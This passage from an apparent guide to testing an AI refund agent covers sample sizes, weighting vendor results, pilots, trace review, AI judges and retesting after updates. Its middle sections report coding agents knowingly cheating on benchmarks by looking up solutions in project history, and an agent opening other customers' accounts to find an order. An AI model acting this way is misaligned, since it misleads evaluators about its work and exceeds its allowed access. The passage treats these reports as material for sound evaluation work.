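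At Changi General Hospital, the testers also checked the steps before the final answer. They compared the facts the tool had extracted from the medical reports with the correct facts, then worked out what the medical guidelines recommended for those facts. The retailer can do the same by checking whether the agent read the delivery date correctly, then working out what the returns policy allows for that date. The retailer needs a trace of the intermediate steps to do this, which testers lacked in four of the 17 cases.

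### What 300 cases can show

Most of the Singapore testers used a few hundred test cases. Suppose the retailer picks 300 past requests at random, hides the outcomes and runs the agent on them in a copy of its order system. Even if the agent pays no unauthorised refunds, its true rate may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent cases all go well is

*(1 − p)³⁰⁰*

This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same bound.

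| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

A clean run of 300 therefore can't confirm the vendor's 0.5%. It shows even less about each type of request. About 90 of the 300 would be disputes, and 90 clean disputes only put the rate for disputes below about 3.3%. The cases also have to be independent. If an employee writes ten stories and has an AI model reword each one 30 times, the retailer may learn little more from the 300 messages than from the original ten stories.

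By the formula, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. A co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes in a guest article in the Singapore report that about 10,000 are enough, but that many give only a 63% chance. A retailer can't test for failures that rare, so it should rely on a firm limit in the payment tool to keep the cost of those failures down.

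### How much weight to give the vendor

Suppose the clerks find six unauthorised refunds in the 300 cases, or 2%. If the true rate were 0.5%, fewer than one test in 200 would turn up that many. The retailer could ignore the vendor's results from now on, but they cover 33 times as many cases as its own. It can instead count them at a discount:

*estimate = (1 + 50w + 6) / (2 + 10,000w + 300)*

Here *w* is the weight on the vendor's results, from 0 to 1. Statisticians call a prior that discounts earlier data this way a power prior. The 1 and the 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate as equally likely before any results come in. This has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the data.

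| Weight | The vendor's results count as | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 in 10,000 | 0.55% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| 10% | 5 in 1,000 | 0.92% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 2% | 1 in 200 | 1.6% | 0.7% to 2.9% |
| 0% | Nothing | 2.3% | 0.9% to 4.3% |

If the retailer gives the vendor's cases full weight, they far outweigh its own, and the six bad refunds hardly affect the estimate. With the vendor's cases weighted at 2%, the retailer should plan for about 16 unauthorised refunds in every 1,000 requests.

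The retailer has to choose the weight in the formula by judging how similar the two settings are. If the vendor ran its test at a shop with the same release, payment limit and kind of order database, half weight might be reasonable. For a test in a mock shop with a different policy, a few per cent might be reasonable. The retailer should write down the weight before running its own test. Otherwise, a manager who wants to launch the agent can pick whichever weight supports launching it.

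If the two sets of results disagree, the retailer should lower the weight on the vendor's data. It can choose the new weight by calculating how well different weights would have predicted the local result. The probability of exactly six failures in 300 is about 0.4% with full weight, 5.2% with 2% weight and 0.3% with no weight. The last figure is low because the uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, including ones as high as 90%. The local result therefore supports a small weight over either extreme. Agreement is a poor reason to raise the weight, because small tests often agree by chance.

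Before lowering the weight, the retailer should check whether its mix of requests explains the gap. Suppose the vendor now reports that 30 of its 50 unauthorised refunds were in disputes, ten in exceptions and ten in routine requests. Reweighting the vendor's rates for each type of request to the retailer's mix gives 2.1%, or about six in 300. The two tests would then agree almost exactly, and the retailer would have good reason to trust those rates.

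### What a pilot adds

Past requests can't show how customers will write to the agent, so the retailer also needs a pilot. In the pilot, the agent could handle 500 real requests and propose a decision on each, while clerks make every payment. The trace has to keep the agent's original proposals, or the retailer will credit the agent with the clerks' corrections.

Suppose the traces show this mix:

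| Type | Share expected | Share in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 30% | 38% |
| Exceptions | 40% | 30% |
| Disputes | 30% | 24% |
| Returned presents | None | 8% |

Neither the vendor nor the retailer had tested returned presents, where the person writing isn't the one who paid. The vendor's success rates for the other three types now give an expected overall rate between 77.5% and 85.5%, depending on how the agent does with presents. Even if the agent properly handled all 40 returned presents in the pilot, its failure rate on presents could still be as high as 7%, so the retailer should test more of these cases or send them to a clerk.

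Traces also show how the agent reached a correct result. An agent might refund the right £30 after opening three other customers' accounts to find the order, or it might try to refund £300, get an error message and then pay £30. In both cases the payment record shows a successful refund.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that a correct result isn't enough, though some people would accept it, because a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do next time and a success may depend on something that changes. For example, an agent that paid a customer the right amount only because a larger payment failed with an error will overpay as soon as the larger payment goes through.

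### Scores that changed when someone read the logs

The same paper gives an example from the airline section of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its researchers tested 13 models, and a task counted only if the agent passed it in all five attempts. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- in nine, the expected answer broke the airline's own policy
- in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous
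- in eight, the database, a tool or the marking was wrong

Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents passed about ten tasks on average either way, so they had almost never passed the faulty ones. Part of the rise was inevitable, because the researchers first looked for faults in tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they checked each fault by hand, and a team at Amazon had separately flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

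The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the policy when customers pressed for an exception. A retailer would care more about that difference than about the score.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent that came with τ-bench had real test questions among the examples in its instructions. The researchers noticed this only when they analysed the agent's logs after the test, and they threw out its results. They also point out that web benchmarks give the same score, zero, to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card number.

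In coding tests, logs have shown that agents sometimes pass by finding the answer, and the size of the problem varies enormously. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs. On one benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, they counted the passed tasks in which an agent had knowingly cheated, often by looking up the solution in the project's history:

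| Model | Passed tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The models ran with different set-ups and internet access, so the lower rates in the newest ones don't prove that they are more honest. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Luo and colleagues report rates of about 1% to 13%. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of the US government's AI testing centre and found that cheating explained at least 0.1% to 4.8% of successes, depending on the benchmark and the method. A buyer who sees only a score therefore can't tell whether reading the logs would barely change it or invalidate it.

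### When the marker is wrong

Few organisations can read thousands of traces by hand, so most of the Singapore testers used AI models as judges. These judges can miss real faults and report false ones. The judge in *OmniStepBench* (2026) sometimes gave points for empty outputs, so its developers sent suspicious scores to a second judge from a different family of models. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified and 12 that were sound.

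A judge also depends on what the record contains. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) describes a judge that flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which outside auditors had found cheating. It missed a run whose crucial script was not in the record.

Ordinary programs can also mark wrongly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that a coding test written to check one particular change may be too strict and reject other good solutions. Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain open-source software reviewed AI-written code and would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The newest model was from September 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a person would.

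METR made that adjustment by mixing in human-written code that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of it. The retailer can do the same by mixing clerks' past refunds with the agent's and not telling the reviewers which is which. If the reviewers call 1% of the clerks' refunds unauthorised, some of the agent's 2% probably comes from an unclear policy.

When a case fails, the reviewer should also ask why. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts failures into four groups: the agent failed, the scoring was wrong, the task was broken, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. The agent's failure rate should include only the first group.

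For a test of 300 cases, clerks should mark every case themselves. An AI judge becomes useful once the agent handles 1,000 requests a month. A clerk can then read every case the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. But if the clerk reads 100 passed cases and finds nothing wrong, up to 3% of passed cases could still be bad, which is more than the rate the retailer is trying to measure. The judge is therefore more useful for finding bad refunds than for showing that they are rare.

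### Testing again after an update

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* says that AI companies sometimes swap a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without telling anyone, so a vendor may not know that its own agent has changed. The retailer should keep a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that it reruns after every known change. The set could include every failure found so far, plus some ordinary requests to check that fixes haven't broken them. Running a few of these cases each week could also reveal an unannounced change.

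To check that a fix works, a buyer needs new tests as well as reruns of old failures. When Luo and colleagues repaired faulty benchmark tasks, they found that agents could sometimes get the same answer another way after a recorded cheat was blocked. They therefore ran agents on the repaired tasks again and checked the new passes as strictly as the old ones. If the vendor fixes an agent that wrongly refunded a worn coat, the retailer should also test it with worn shoes and a different excuse.

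After a big update, the retailer's old results also come from a different agent, so it should discount them as it does the vendor's. Suppose it drops the vendor's old results and gives its own first test half weight, so that six failures in 300 count as three in 150. If a new test finds one failure in 300, the estimated failure rate is (1 + 3 + 1) / (2 + 150 + 300), or about 1.1%.

### Can a small shop afford this?

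Many of the Singapore tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks. At £20 an hour, that work would cost £1,000 to £2,000. Computing usually costs less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports average costs from $13 to just over $450 for running one agent through one benchmark.

Whether these tests are worth running depends on what the shop sells. At 1,000 requests a month and a 1.6% rate of unauthorised refunds, a laptop shop loses about £6,400 a month and a kettle shop about £480. The laptop shop would be foolish to skip the tests, but the kettle shop could reasonably mark 100 cases, set a low payment limit and do no more. Singapore AISI likewise advises organisations with few resources to start with a small, focused sample.

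Lack of expertise is an obstacle as well as lack of money. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the head of one testing firm says the cost and complexity are too much for organisations without AI expertise or large security budgets.

Shops that use the same agent could share the work of marking cases. If 20 shops each marked 50 of their own cases, which would take each shop perhaps four hours, they would have 1,000 between them. If they published each shop's results by type of request, they would also see how much the failure rate varies between shops.

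Another option is third-party assurance, in which outside experts examine an AI system and how an organisation built and uses it. An independent verification organisation could do this where one exists. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, with interview questions for everyone from managers to users and a four-level scale for grading the findings. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. The interviews uncovered a problem with the company's project that no test of the tool's accuracy would have found. According to one interviewee, the company had started the project because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI, and another described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

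There is some evidence that outside testing is practical, but much less that it works. Kim and colleagues interviewed 11 people about the two systems and asked six experts what they thought of the method. They collected no data on how well either system performed, and the company had already shut its tool down. The experts mostly thought the method usable, though one couldn't imagine any former employer volunteering for it. PwC, which sells such services, helped fund the research.

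The Singapore pilot showed that organisations and testers can design and run tests within weeks. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that IMDA and the foundation opened a follow-up programme in July 2025. But the pilot's organisers chose not to see the test results, so their report can't show whether the tests predicted how the applications performed later. Shops that shared a test could find out if each recorded its estimated failure rate before launch and compared it with the rate in its traces six months later.
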